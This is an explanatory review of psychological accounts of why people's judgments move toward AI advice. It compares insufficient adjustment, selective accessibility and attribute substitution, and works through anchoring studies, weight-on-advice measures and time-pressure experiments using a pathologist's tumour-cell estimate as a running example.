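# Why AI advice pulls human judgment: insufficient adjustment, selective accessibility and attribute substitution compared

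## How the pull of AI advice is defined and measured

AI advice is an estimate, label or recommendation that an AI system gives to a person, such as a doctor, manager or official, who then makes the decision. People who see the advice before they decide tend to end up closer to it than they would have on their own. Psychologists disagree about why. Their explanations concern mental processes that nobody can observe directly, so researchers measure the movement towards the advice, which they can do in several ways.

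Suppose a pathologist has to estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. The estimate matters because genetic tests on tumour tissue need a minimum share of tumour cells to be reliable. Alone, the pathologist would say 50%. An AI system shows an estimate of 80%, and the pathologist answers 60%.

The 50% is the unaided judgment, meaning the answer that a person gives, or would have given, without the advice. The pull is the share of the distance from the unaided judgment to the advice that the final judgment covers:

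pull = (final judgment − unaided judgment) / (advice − unaided judgment)

Here the pull is (60 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 10/30, or 1/3. A pathologist who ignored the system would have a pull of 0, and one who answered 80% would have a pull of 1. If the pathologist distrusted the system and went down to 45%, the pull would be negative, at −5/30, or −1/6. Psychologists call movement towards a value assimilation and movement away from it contrast.

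The unaided judgment in the formula is hard to measure because once someone has seen the 80%, researchers can't find out what that person would have said at that moment without it. They either ask the person for an answer before showing the advice or ask other people who never see it, and each method has its own limitations.

### Anchoring and the wheel of fortune

Psychologists studied this kind of drift long before AI systems gave anyone advice. An anchor is a value that a person considers before making a judgment and that pulls the judgment towards it. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 in front of participants, then asked them about quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Participants first said whether the wheel's number was higher or lower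 than the true figure, then gave an estimate by moving up or down from that number. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw a 10 and 45% among those who saw a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

The wheel was rigged to stop at one of those two numbers (Collins, 2025, *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*), but participants had every reason to think it was random. The number therefore gave them no information about the United Nations, and any effect it had on their answers was an error.

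Tversky and Kahneman attributed the result to adjustment that stops too soon. But their instructions told people to move up or down from the number, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people adjust without being told to.

*Incorporating the Irrelevant* (Chapman and Johnson, 2000) distinguishes three meanings of "anchoring": a procedure in which people see a salient but uninformative number before they estimate something, the result that their estimate lies too close to that number, and the mental process that produces this result. It is easy to confuse the result with the process. A researcher who finds that people's answers have moved towards an AI system's estimate and calls this anchoring seems to have explained the shift, but has so far only described it.

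AI advice also differs from the wheel in two ways. It usually carries information, so moving towards it need not be a mistake. And the pathologist is not asked whether the true share is above or below 80%. Chapman and Johnson report that anchoring can occur without that comparison if people pay enough attention to the number. In one experiment, five pages of computations with large numbers raised later estimates of cancer incidence, but a single page did not. The wheel's number and the AI's advice are both provided anchors, meaning that they come from outside. A self-generated anchor is a starting value that people think of themselves, as when someone multiplies the first few figures of a long product and guesses the rest from there.

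### Weight on advice

In the usual advice experiment, a person makes an estimate, sees the advice, and may then revise. The pull of the advice, called weight on advice, is calculated from the first estimate, the advice and the final estimate. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used this measure with 202 people who guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds (the true weight was 164). One group read that the figure came from an algorithm and the other that it came from earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm had averaged earlier participants' guesses. The mean weight on advice was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one. Because both groups saw the same number, the difference must come from what people believed about its source.

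The pull cannot be calculated when the unaided judgment equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. When the two are close, small changes in the answer give extreme values: someone who would have said 78%, sees 80% and answers 74% has a pull of −2. Logg and colleagues followed common practice and clipped every value below 0 to 0 and every value above 1 to 1. Clipping limits the outliers, but it can also make random variation look like a pull. Suppose two pathologists ignore the 80% advice, and their second answers change by chance from 50% to 47% and 53%. Their pulls are −0.1 and +0.1, which average zero. After clipping they are 0 and 0.1, which average 0.05.

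*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment very close to the 50/80/60 case. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the tumour cell percentage in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The interface also marked the cells that the system had detected. To avoid values outside the range from 0 to 1, Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of the measure that divides the distance the expert's estimate moved by that distance plus the distance still left to the advice, ignoring the direction of both. The mean was 0.51.

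For an answer of 60%, the variant gives 10 / (20 + 10), or 1/3, as before. For the distrustful answer of 45%, it gives 5 / (35 + 5), or +1/8, although the pathologist moved away from the system's advice. The variant counts both contrast and random variation as pull, so 0.51 is probably somewhat too high.

Rosbach and colleagues supported this with a regression that does keep direction. It predicts the final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI estimate together, with coefficients of 0.55 and 0.44. This looks like solid evidence, but all 28 experts had the AI system in the second round, so no group looked at the same images twice without help. A second look at a slide is partly a fresh judgment, and it would somewhat resemble a reasonably accurate AI estimate even if the expert never saw that estimate, because both depend on the same cells. However, the effect persisted in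 weaker form where the AI estimates were poor, which a fresh look would not easily produce. Some of the 0.44 may therefore come from looking at the slide again, but hardly all of it.

Even with better data, the average pull cannot show whether everyone compromised with the advice or some copied it while others ignored it. Suppose two clinics each have three pathologists who would estimate 50% on their own. In one clinic, all three see the system's estimate of 80% and answer 60%. In the other, two ignore the system and answer 50%, while the third copies it and answers 80%. The average pull is 1/3 in both clinics, so only the individual answers can distinguish them.

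In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2022) concluded from more than 50,000 anchored estimates that a person's susceptibility to anchoring is not measured reliably. So a high pull on a few slides does not show that a pathologist is easily swayed.

### The anchoring index

Sometimes nobody can ask for an answer beforehand, or the question itself would spoil the experiment, since people who have already committed to a number may defend it. The alternative is to compare groups. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, had a calibration group estimate a set of uncertain quantities with no anchor in sight. They then took anchors from the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers and showed them to other people, who judged whether each anchor was too high or too low and went on to make their own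 estimates. The anchoring index that later researchers took from this work comes in two versions. With a low and a high anchor, it is

anchoring index = (median of high-anchor group − median of low-anchor group) / (high anchor − low anchor)

*An Experimental Study on Anchoring Effect of Consumers' Price Judgment* divides the difference between people's answers by the difference between the anchors, and gives the usual range of the result as 0 to 1. For the wheel of fortune, the result is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. The random number moved people's answers about as much, in proportion, as the AI estimate moved the imaginary pathologist's.

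With a single anchor, the unanchored group takes the place of the second anchor:

anchoring index = (median of anchored group − median of unanchored group) / (anchor − median of unanchored group)

That is the formula for pull with group medians in place of one person's answers. It depends on having a decent unanchored group. Tversky and Kahneman gave no median for people who saw no wheel, so readers can't tell from their article whether the 10 lowered estimates more than the 65 raised them. In *Cognitive Biases of Consumers' Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China*, people in a preliminary survey found it hard to estimate how common foodborne disease was without a hint, so the researchers used an official prevalence figure in place of the unanchored median. The index then measures distance from the official figure, which may be far from what people would have guessed.

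An index computed from medians can be 0 even when some people follow the advice. In the clinic where two pathologists ignore the system and one copies it, the median answer is 50% and the index is 0, but the mean weight on advice is 1/3.

Neither measure accounts for how unsure people were. Lee and Morewedge (2021) distinguish noise, the width of the range of values a person finds plausible, from anchoring bias, the failure to move far enough through that range. A pathologist who finds any value from 40% to 60% plausible and answers 60% has stopped at the edge nearest the advice. One who finds any value from 20% to 80% plausible and also answers 60% has moved well into the range, but the pull is 1/3 for both.

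### Agreement with the system

Many decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, have no scale on which a person's answer could shift partway toward the advice. For these, researchers usually measure the agreement rate instead, which is the share of decisions in which the person's answer matches the system's.

Converting an estimate to a yes or no can hide how far advice moved it. Direct DNA sequencing, for instance, requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist estimates 50%, sees the system's estimate of 80% and revises to 60%, all three figures mean that the sample qualifies, so the pathologist agrees with the system both before and after seeing its estimate. With a cut-off of 55%, the same small shift would change the pathologist's answer from no to yes and look like complete deference to the system. With a cut-off of 70%, the answer would stay no and the pathologist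 would look independent.

People may also agree with a system because they would have reached the same answer without it, so the agreement rate alone is a poor measure of the advice's effect. Suppose a hospital finds that its pathologists match the system in 90% of cases. If they would have matched it in 85% without seeing its output, the advice accounts for a net change of five points. Even that change doesn't show how people used the advice, as Collins points out about an experiment in which online workers saw an AI recommendation while predicting whether students would pass a class. One worker may start from the system's answer and reason away from it, while another may defer to the system unless there is a clear reason not to, and both would leave the same record of agreements and disagreements.

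In Rosbach and colleagues' data, both the size of the AI's influence and whether it helped depend on the measure. The experts' estimates moved about halfway to the AI's estimates on average, but experts switched to the AI's side of the 25% line in only 67 of 560 judgments. Of those switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, yet the experts' average error across all estimates was smaller with the AI than without it.

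The 38 wrong switches are the kind of case people call overreliance, which means following AI advice when the person's own information should have led them to reject it. Automation bias, a term that predates today's AI systems, is narrower and covers only errors people make because they use an automated aid's output in place of searching for and weighing information themselves. Rosbach and colleagues count the 38 cases as automation bias and report a rate of about 7%. But counting wrong switches doesn't establish that the AI advice caused them. An expert's estimate can move from 27% one day to 23% a fortnight later, crossing the cutoff without any AI advice, and some of the 38 switches may have happened this way.

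### Three accounts of the same answer

On the insufficient adjustment account, the pathologist starts at the system's 80%, moves down in steps and stops too early, at 60%. On the selective accessibility account, considering 80% makes knowledge that fits a high figure easier to recall, and the pathologist arrives at 60% by relying on that one-sided evidence. On the attribute substitution account, the pathologist unknowingly replaces the hard question of what share of the cells are tumour cells with the easier question of what the system said.

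Taken strictly, that last account predicts that the pathologist will adopt the system's answer of 80%. It most naturally produces an average of 60% in the clinic where one pathologist in three copies the system and the others ignore it. An individual answer of 60% may also be reasonable, since a pathologist who regards the system as fallible but informative could give its 80% a third of the weight and their own 50% the rest.

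## Insufficient adjustment and how it has been tested

Insufficient adjustment is the oldest of the three accounts and the easiest to write down as a procedure. If the pathologist starts at the system's 80% and works downwards in steps, the answer should depend on how much time and effort the pathologist can spend on those steps. Most of the research on the account tests this prediction.

### Testing, moving and stopping

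Tversky and Kahneman's proposal did not explain why people would stop adjusting too early. Epley and Gilovich (2001), in *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, described adjustment as a test-operate-test-exit (TOTE) loop. The pathologist first asks whether the 80% on the screen is plausible. If it isn't, the pathologist tries a lower value, say 76%, and repeats the test, giving the first value that seems plausible as the answer.

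The bias arises because many values seem plausible and people stop adjusting at the first one they reach. Suppose the pathologist would accept anything from 40% to 60%. Adjusting down from 80%, the pathologist stops at 60%. A colleague with the same range who saw an estimate of 20% would adjust up and stop at 40%. Both would find either answer plausible, but their answers differ by 20 points because they started from different estimates. Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, used this to explain why adjustments tend to fall short. The explanation also implies that people who are less sure should stay closer to the advice. A pathologist who would accept anything from 20% to 80% finds the system's figure of 80% plausible immediately and does not adjust it.

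Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, turned the loop into an equation for how far someone has moved from the anchor after t seconds:

adjustment(t) = floor(t / pause) × strength, if t < number × pause

adjustment(t) = number × strength, if t ≥ number × pause

Strength is the size of each step, pause is the time between steps, and number is the most steps the person will take. The floor function rounds down, so only completed steps count.

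Suppose the pathologist moves 4 points every 3 seconds and takes at most five steps. After 10 seconds the pathologist has completed three steps, or 12 points, and answers 68%. From 15 seconds on, all five steps are complete and the answer stays at 60%. If the unaided judgment is 50%, the pull falls as time passes:

| Time with the advice | Steps completed | Answer | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0 | 80% | 1 |
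| 10 seconds | 3 | 68% | 0.6 |
| 15 seconds or more | 5 | 60% | 0.33 |

A pathologist who has to answer within 2 seconds gives the same answer as one who copies the system, although on the insufficient adjustment account the first lacks time to adjust and the second doesn't try.

The plausible range and the equation both give 60% here, but for different reasons. With the plausible range, the loop ends because 60% seems acceptable to the pathologist. The equation stops after five steps and has no term for what the pathologist believes about the sample. If the pathologist would accept only values from 65% to 75%, the loop would end at 72%, the first acceptable value on the way down, while the equation with the same settings would still give 60%. The equation is therefore a narrower claim than the loop. Its steps are also all the same size, which may be wrong. Röseler and colleagues mention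 in a footnote that in another team's price negotiation data, people's steps became smaller as they went along.

On either version, a time limit affects the answer only if it runs out before the person would have stopped anyway. For the pathologist in the table, a 20-second limit would make no difference, and a 10-second limit would raise the answer by 8 points.

### Why anyone would stop early

Someone who stops adjusting at the first acceptable value could get closer to their own best estimate by continuing. Lieder and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, argue that stopping early can still be sensible, because each further step takes time and improves accuracy by less than the one before. Their account is called resource-rational because it treats people as making good use of limited time and attention.

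A simplified version of the pathologist's case shows how this could work. Suppose the harm from a wrong estimate equals the square of the error, and the pathologist's own 50% is the right answer. At 80%, the error is 30 points and the harm is 900. The first 4-point step reduces the error to 26 and the harm by 224, to 676. The next four steps reduce the harm by 192, 160, 128 and 96, and a sixth would reduce it by 64. If the time and effort of each step are equivalent to 80 units of harm, the fifth step is worth taking and the sixth isn't, so the pathologist stops at 60%.

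If the stakes double, so does every saving. The sixth step then saves 128 and the seventh only 64, so the pathologist stops at 56%. If the stakes stay the same but the pathologist is in a hurry and each step costs 150, only the first three steps are worth taking, and the answer is 68%. The pathologist can't do these sums without knowing the right answer, so the claim is only that people take close to the number of steps worth taking.

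On this view, the pull of an anchor is a side effect of saving effort, and accepting that pull can be reasonable even when the anchor came from a wheel of fortune. This defence differs from the argument that advice deserves some weight because it is informative. Röseler and colleagues acknowledge that the same research group found people relying more on anchors when time was costly, but add that the task was so unlike the usual experiments that it is hard to tell whether the effect was anchoring.

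People may also stop adjusting because a large adjustment feels extreme. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) reports that people adjusted less after considering whether the outcome would fall within a small distance of the anchor than after considering a larger distance. A pathologist might therefore stop at 60% because contradicting the system by more than 20 points seems drastic, even if 50% seems just as plausible. That would still be insufficient adjustment, but more time to think might not correct it.

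### Provided and self-generated anchors

The loop implies that someone who stops at "good enough" should have higher standards when money is at stake, and so should move further from the anchor. Psychologists tested this long before they tested time limits. In most experiments, including the one with the wheel of fortune, paying people for accuracy made little or no difference. Many researchers concluded that people do not adjust from an anchor that someone else gives them.

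Epley and Gilovich accepted this conclusion for provided anchors but rejected it for self-generated ones. Someone asked when George Washington became president may not know the year but may remember that the United States declared independence in 1776. They know that 1776 is too early and work forward from it. In their 2001 experiments, people who explained how they reached their answers mentioned adjusting only when they had thought of the starting value themselves.

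In *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), Epley and Gilovich compared people who started from different self-generated values, and also compared people's estimates with the correct answers. Adjustments tended to fall short on both comparisons. Later experiments found that incentives and forewarning (telling people beforehand that anchors bias estimates) increased adjustment from self-generated anchors but did not change the effect of provided ones. By 2006, Epley and Gilovich had concluded that selective accessibility, rather than insufficient adjustment, produces the effect in the standard experiment with a provided number.

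This matters for AI advice because the system's 80% is a provided anchor. If Epley and Gilovich were right, the pathologist does not adjust down from 80% at all, and insufficient adjustment is the wrong explanation even if it fits the answer of 60%.

Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) disagreed in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*. They argued that money fails to move people away from provided anchors because people often don't know which way to move. Someone asked to guess the average number of hairs on a buffalo after seeing the figure 500,000 might guess 520,000 with no confidence. If they then learn that they will be paid for accuracy, they have no particular reason to go higher. They may worry that they have already gone too far, or in the wrong direction, and move back towards 500,000.

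Their first experiment tested this worry by asking 179 students to estimate the distance from Detroit to Phoenix after considering 1,200 miles. Some students read whether the true distance was more or less than 1,200 miles, and the rest had to decide for themselves. Afterwards they all said whether their estimate was more likely to be too high or too low. Of those who had to decide for themselves, 27% thought they had moved too little from 1,200 miles, compared with 51% of those who knew the direction.

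In the next experiment, 249 students answered ten questions, such as the length of the Mississippi, and some of them competed for a $100 prize for accuracy. When students knew whether the true answer was above or below the anchor, the prize moved their estimates further from it, weakening anchoring on all ten questions. It had no reliable effect on students who didn't know the direction. Knowing the direction also reduced the anchoring index by itself, from an average of 0.51 to 0.32. Simmons and colleagues suggest that this may be because fewer people adjusted the wrong way.

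People can also work out for themselves which way to adjust when an anchor is obviously wrong. When 127 people had a chance to revise their answers for a prize, they moved further away from absurd anchors, such as 2005 for the year the television show *Seinfeld* first aired. They moved slightly back toward believable anchors, such as 1995.

Simmons and colleagues challenged the distinction between the two kinds of anchor most directly, by finding that a prize for accuracy had opposite effects on people who started from the same self-generated number. They asked some people for the highest body temperature ever recorded in a human and others for the average body temperature of a bobcat. Both groups were likely to start from normal human body temperature, but only those with the human question could be sure that the answer was higher. The prize moved estimates 0.24 standard deviations further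 from the starting value on the human question and 0.21 closer to it on the bobcat question.

Some of this evidence is weak. The crucial difference in the $100 experiment was only just statistically significant, and one follow-up had only 57 participants. The bobcat result comes from 225 of the 331 participants, because Simmons and colleagues excluded those who looked up the answer, gave the wrong normal temperature or said they hadn't used it. But the bobcat and *Seinfeld* results are clearer than the others, and they are hard to explain if people never adjust from provided anchors.

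On this argument, the effect of taking more care depends on the pathologist's unaided judgment. A pathologist whose own look at the slide suggests 50% is fairly sure that the system's figure of 80% is too high, and should move further down when the case is serious. One whose own look suggests 75% can't be sure whether the truth is above or below 80%, and may move back towards 80% when trying to be careful.

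Advice experiments usually ask for the person's own answer before showing the advice. Röseler and colleagues, in their study of how reliably researchers can measure susceptibility to anchoring, point out that this first answer can act as a second anchor. The pathologist who has already written down 50% may start there, move up towards the system's 80% and stop too early at 60%. That adjustment is also insufficient, but it results in too little use of the advice. The pull is 1/3 whether the pathologist came down 20 points from the system's figure or went up 10 from their own, so researchers can't tell from the final answer which happened.

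### Replications of the effort experiments

The evidence that effort changes how far people move from their own anchors has not held up well. In *Replicating Epley and Gilovich*, Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2022) repeated three of the original studies with 653 people in total. They tested forewarning, cognitive load (a second task that takes up some attention) and need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking). None of these changed the size of the anchoring effect for self-generated or provided anchors, though the effect itself appeared reliably.

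The original forewarning experiment had only 48 participants, according to Norris (2019). FORRT's record of replications of *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists another failed replication from 2021, in which a different team found evidence that forewarning does not affect adjustment from self-generated anchors.

The finding on need for cognition depends on a score for how susceptible each person is to anchoring. Across the 41 studies in which Röseler and colleagues could check such scores, a person's susceptibility on one question had an average correlation of only about 0.13 with their susceptibility on another. A personality trait can hardly predict a score this inconsistent. In the usual advice experiment, how far someone moves from their own first answer towards the advice is fairly consistent from question to question, but this measures how they weigh the advice against their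 own estimate, which is not the same as susceptibility to an anchor.

In *Does ego depletion reduce judgment adjustment for both internally and externally generated anchors?*, Röseler, Schütz and colleagues (2020) tested whether mentally tired people adjust less. Ego depletion is the idea that people avoid further effort after demanding mental work, so if adjusting takes effort, depleted people should stop sooner. The team preregistered the experiment, fixing their methods and hypotheses before collecting data, and their final sample had 650 people. Depletion didn't change anchoring, whether people generated the anchor themselves or were given it. This is limited evidence against adjustment, because psychologists disagree about whether ego depletion exists, and a tiring task that doesn't reduce people's effort can't show whether adjustment needs effort.

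*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a larger project that was also preregistered, tested several influences on provided anchors in 1,968 people and found that cognitive load increased anchoring. This conflicts with the replications, which had found no effect of load, and with Epley and Gilovich's view that effort matters only for self-generated anchors. The simplest explanation is probably that distraction somewhat strengthens the pull of provided numbers and that experiments with a few hundred people often miss the effect. Greater anchoring under load fits insufficient adjustment, but a distracted person may also be worse at remembering evidence against the anchor, so the finding doesn't show that insufficient adjustment is the cause.

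### Four studies of time pressure

Varying time is a more direct test because the equation includes time. Before 2025, five publications had examined whether people stay closer to an anchor when they have less time, with mixed results. For example, time pressure strengthened anchoring when people judged the feelings of characters in stories but not when consumers judged prices. None of their studies were preregistered.

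In December 2025, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues published four preregistered studies with 898 participants in total. They reported every study they had run on anchoring and time pressure, not just the ones that worked.

In the river study, 180 people estimated the lengths of 30 rivers. Each question included a hint that the true length was above or below a figure about half or twice the real length. Some participants had two minutes for all 30 rivers, less time than anyone had needed in a trial run. The analysis used only the first six rivers, so that even hurried participants would have answered them. The hints had a large effect. Estimates were on average 1,567 km longer after high figures than after low ones, although the rivers were equally long on average. The gap was 1,629 km under time pressure and 1,507 km without it. This small difference is in the predicted direction but well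 within what chance would produce.

Röseler and colleagues acknowledge that their check on the time pressure was weak. The limit cut the median time from 266 to 124 seconds, but the two groups agreed about equally with the statement "I hurried up". They differed strongly on a second statement, about feeling time pressure. The three statements were so inconsistent with each other that the preregistered plan relied on the first alone. People may also have adjusted faster rather than taking fewer steps. In the pathologist's case, a step every 2 seconds instead of every 3 would allow all five steps in 10 seconds, and the answer would be 60% despite the limit.

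In the city study, 290 participants saw pairs of European cities and marked the distance between them on a line from 0 to 1,300 km, after a controlled time of 4, 10, 16 or 22 seconds. A hint served as the anchor and gave a figure 40% above or below the true distance. To measure adjustment, Röseler and colleagues divided the distance between the estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor. A score of 0 means that someone repeated the anchor, and 1 means that they gave the true value. Insufficient adjustment predicts an average below 1, but the average was 1.29, which means that people on average moved past the true value.

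For two cities 411 km apart, the average estimate was between 609 and 650 km after a low anchor, depending on the time limit, and between 415 and 453 km after a high one. The adjustment score ignores direction, so it would also count an estimate on the wrong side of the anchor as adjustment. In an analysis that kept direction, raising the anchor by 100 km still lowered estimates by about 56 km. This is a contrast effect, the opposite of the usual anchoring result.

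Time again made no difference, with almost identical adjustment after 4 and 22 seconds. However, participants could respond only in the last 2 seconds of each question, so the pressure when answering may have been the same in every condition. Röseler and colleagues think it more likely that people began adjusting earlier, since the line was already on the screen in grey. They don't know why people overshot. The line itself may have contributed. A hint that the distance is more than some low figure leaves most of the line open above it, so people who mark a spot somewhere in the open part will tend to land too high.

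In the letter study, 60 people in a laboratory looked for 2 seconds at a block of the letters "b" and "d" and then chose which of two numbers was the count of "b"s. Everyone did rounds with and without a hint, such as "There are more than 15". When there was a hint, the wrong number was closer than the right one to the number in the hint. People had 1 second to choose in some rounds and unlimited time in others. The hints did not make people choose the wrong number significantly more often, and time pressure did not change that.

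Röseler and colleagues had planned for 100 participants, and with 60 the study had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting the smallest effect they had considered. On average, people made the fewest correct choices when they had both a hint and a time limit, which is the direction the account predicts, and a larger study might have detected an effect.

In the last study, 368 people answered classic questions, such as how tall the tallest redwood is and how fast a house cat can run. They first saw an answer that supposedly came from an earlier participant, and some then had 7 seconds to give their own. Those under time pressure took 4.2 seconds on average, and the others took 9.9. The answers they had seen strongly influenced both groups, and the effect was no stronger under time pressure.

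Of the four, this design comes closest to AI advice, because the number came from a source that had apparently tried to answer the question. Röseler and colleagues see that as a possible weakness. People tend to give other people's answers less weight than their own, and if a stable habit of doing so decided the results, there would be no reason to expect time pressure to change them. The study also dropped 52 people who failed to answer in time, and the slowest thinkers in the hurried group may have been the most affected. Experiments that gave people more time with actual AI advice test the prediction without relying on a stranger's example answer.

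Across the four studies, the pooled correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.045 to 0.086). This rules out anything but a small effect, but the pooled figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because people in the city and letter studies did not end up closer to the anchor in the first place, so there was no pull for extra time to weaken. Most of the useful evidence comes from the river and redwood studies, which had 548 people between them. In both, people under time pressure answered in roughly half the time, and the anchor's pull hardly changed.

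Defenders of the equation could reply that it doesn't specify how long a step takes. If the pathologist needed only half a second per step, all five would take 2.5 seconds, and a limit of 4 or 7 seconds would not interrupt them. Röseler and colleagues doubt that steps are this fast, partly because people in other experiments could report their adjustments one step at a time. But in at least one of those experiments the instructions told participants to adjust in one direction, so, as with the wheel of fortune, the reports can't show that people adjust unprompted.

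### Adjusting in both directions

Röseler and colleagues propose discarding the current version of the model, but the only assumption they want to drop is that people always move away from the anchor. They still think adjustment offers the best prospects for explaining anchoring, partly because a model that describes a process over time can make exact predictions, which lets other researchers prove it wrong, as the four studies may have done.

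On their revised model, the pathologist might go from 80% down to 56%, decide this is too far, and come back to 60%. More time or effort could then add steps without moving the final estimate further from the anchor. This would explain why need for cognition and cognitive load had no effect in the replications, and it agrees with Simmons and colleagues' finding that people sometimes use a second chance to move back toward the anchor.

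The revision makes the account harder to test, however. If people can step in either direction, an answer of 60% fits the model whether the pathologist took 5 seconds or 50, and the model no longer explains why people tend to finish on the anchor's side of their unaided judgment. It needs a rule for when people turn back. Simmons and colleagues suggest that people do so when they aren't sure of the direction. But in the river study the hints gave everyone the direction, and more time did not take people further from the anchor. Time and motivation are different, so this does not refute Simmons and colleagues. Testing their rule would require a study that varied the time limit, the reward and people's certainty about the direction together, which none of these experiments did.

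## Insufficient adjustment tested with AI advice

In the anchoring studies that asked about rivers and redwoods, people with less time gave estimates no closer to the numbers they had seen. In most experiments that vary time with AI advice, however, people follow the advice more when they have to hurry. Either people treat AI advice differently from an ordinary anchor, or the AI experiments measure something other than adjustment.

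### Ten to 25 seconds per student

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues ran the first direct test in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (preprint 2020, journal version 2022). They reasoned that if people start from the AI's answer and run out of time to adjust, more time should help them move away from wrong advice.

Forty-seven people recruited online predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. Each case gave ten facts about a student, such as absences, past failures and weekly study hours. In 15 practice cases, participants made a prediction and then saw the correct answer and the AI's prediction. They also read that the AI was 85% accurate, which was true of the practice cases. On new cases it was right about two-thirds of the time.

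Participants then judged 36 new cases with the AI's prediction on the screen. In eight of these, Rastogi and colleagues reversed a correct prediction to create a mistake that people with some practice could notice. This left the advice right in only 58.3% of cases. Each participant worked through four blocks of nine cases, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case in random order, and couldn't move on early.

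On the reversed cases, people disagreed with the advice 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. In a regression, the probability of disagreeing rose by 0.01 per second (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.018), or about 15 percentage points over the whole range. On the other 28 cases, disagreement stayed near 10% at every time limit, so extra time didn't make people more likely to disagree in general. The result is fragile because each time limit covered only 94 judgments of reversed cases, and the lower end of the interval is a rise of only 1.5 points over the whole range.

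It isn't obvious what people adjust when the only possible answers are "pass" and "fail". It may be their confidence. Suppose a participant starts out 85% sure that a student will fail, because the AI predicts it, and loses 8 points of confidence every 4 seconds while reading about the student. After 10 seconds the participant has taken two steps, is 69% sure and answers "fail". After 20 seconds the participant has taken five steps, is 45% sure and answers "pass".

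The results are consistent with insufficient adjustment, but also with no adjustment at all. People with more time can read more of the ten facts, and so judge the student better. If people working alone had spotted the right answer in 50% of the reversed cases after 10 seconds and 70% after 25, the advice would have made almost no difference at either time limit. The experiment can't rule this out because it had no group that worked alone.

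### More time where the AI is unsure

Extra time doesn't always help, because it can also move people away from correct advice. Suppose extra time lowers agreement with wrong advice from 90% to 70%, and agreement with right advice from 95% to 90%. If the AI is right in half of cases, people's accuracy rises from 52.5% to 60%. If the AI is right in 90% of cases, accuracy falls from 86.5% to 84%.

Rastogi and colleagues therefore proposed giving people more time on the cases where the AI's confidence is low. They tested this with 479 people and the same student task. This time they trained the AI on only seven of the ten facts, so that participants had information the AI lacked. The AI's confidence was fairly high (a probability of at least 75% for its prediction) in 20 of the 40 cases and low in the other 20.

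One group worked without advice, and the other four saw the AI's predictions under different time limits. The last group also saw a label marking the AI's confidence as low or high.

| Group | Time when the AI was unsure | Accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong | Accuracy on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 25 seconds | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| Same time for every case | 17.5 seconds | 36.4% | 61.5% |
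| Random time | 10 or 25 seconds | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| More time when the AI was unsure | 25 seconds | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| More time and a confidence label | 25 seconds | 43.8% | 61.9% |

The AI alone was right in 60% of cases, so the advice barely changed overall accuracy. But in the cases where the AI was unsure and wrong, people with 25 seconds were right 61.8% of the time without advice and only 37.5% of the time with it.

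Extra time by itself did little to close this gap. Raising the limit from 17.5 to 25 seconds was associated with an improvement of about one point, and adding the label at 25 seconds with another six. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the label and the time allocation, because nobody saw the label without the extra time. But most of the improvement clearly came from the label, perhaps in combination with the extra time. The label also gave people a good reason to discount the advice, which would help them however the advice had influenced them.

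On cases where the AI was confident, the result went against the insufficient adjustment account. People who had only 10 seconds for these cases, and no label, agreed with the AI 84% of the time, while the two groups that had 17.5 seconds on average agreed about 88% of the time. Rastogi and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that participants who got extra time only on the AI's weakest predictions came to think it was worse than it was. If so, agreement depends on trust as well as on time to adjust.

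### What agreement can and can't show

Rastogi and colleagues measured anchoring by how often people agreed with the AI, and justified this with a mathematical model. It starts from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. A rational person would multiply three ratios: how strongly their own evidence favours "pass" over "fail", how strongly the AI's output does, and how likely passing seemed beforehand (the prior). Multiplying is correct if the evidence and the AI's output are independent once the true outcome is fixed. The model then adds an exponent to each ratio to represent bias:

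odds of "pass" = (own evidence)^α × (AI output)^β × (prior)^γ

If all three exponents are 1, the person is unbiased. An exponent above 1 gives its ratio too much influence. In this model, anchoring on AI advice means β is above 1, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes, means γ is above 1.

Suppose someone's own evidence favours "pass" by 5 to 1, the AI's output favours "fail" by 4 to 1, and passing and failing seemed equally likely beforehand. The unbiased odds of "pass" are 5 × 1/4, or 1.25, so the person should answer "pass". Three different changes would each turn that answer into "fail":

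| What happens | Own evidence | AI output | Odds of "pass" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 5 | 1/4 | 5/4 | Pass |
| The AI's weight doubles (β = 2) | 5 | (1/4)² = 1/16 | 5/16 | Fail |
| The advice makes some evidence for "pass" harder to recall | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | Fail |
| The person has less time to read, with no bias | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Fail |

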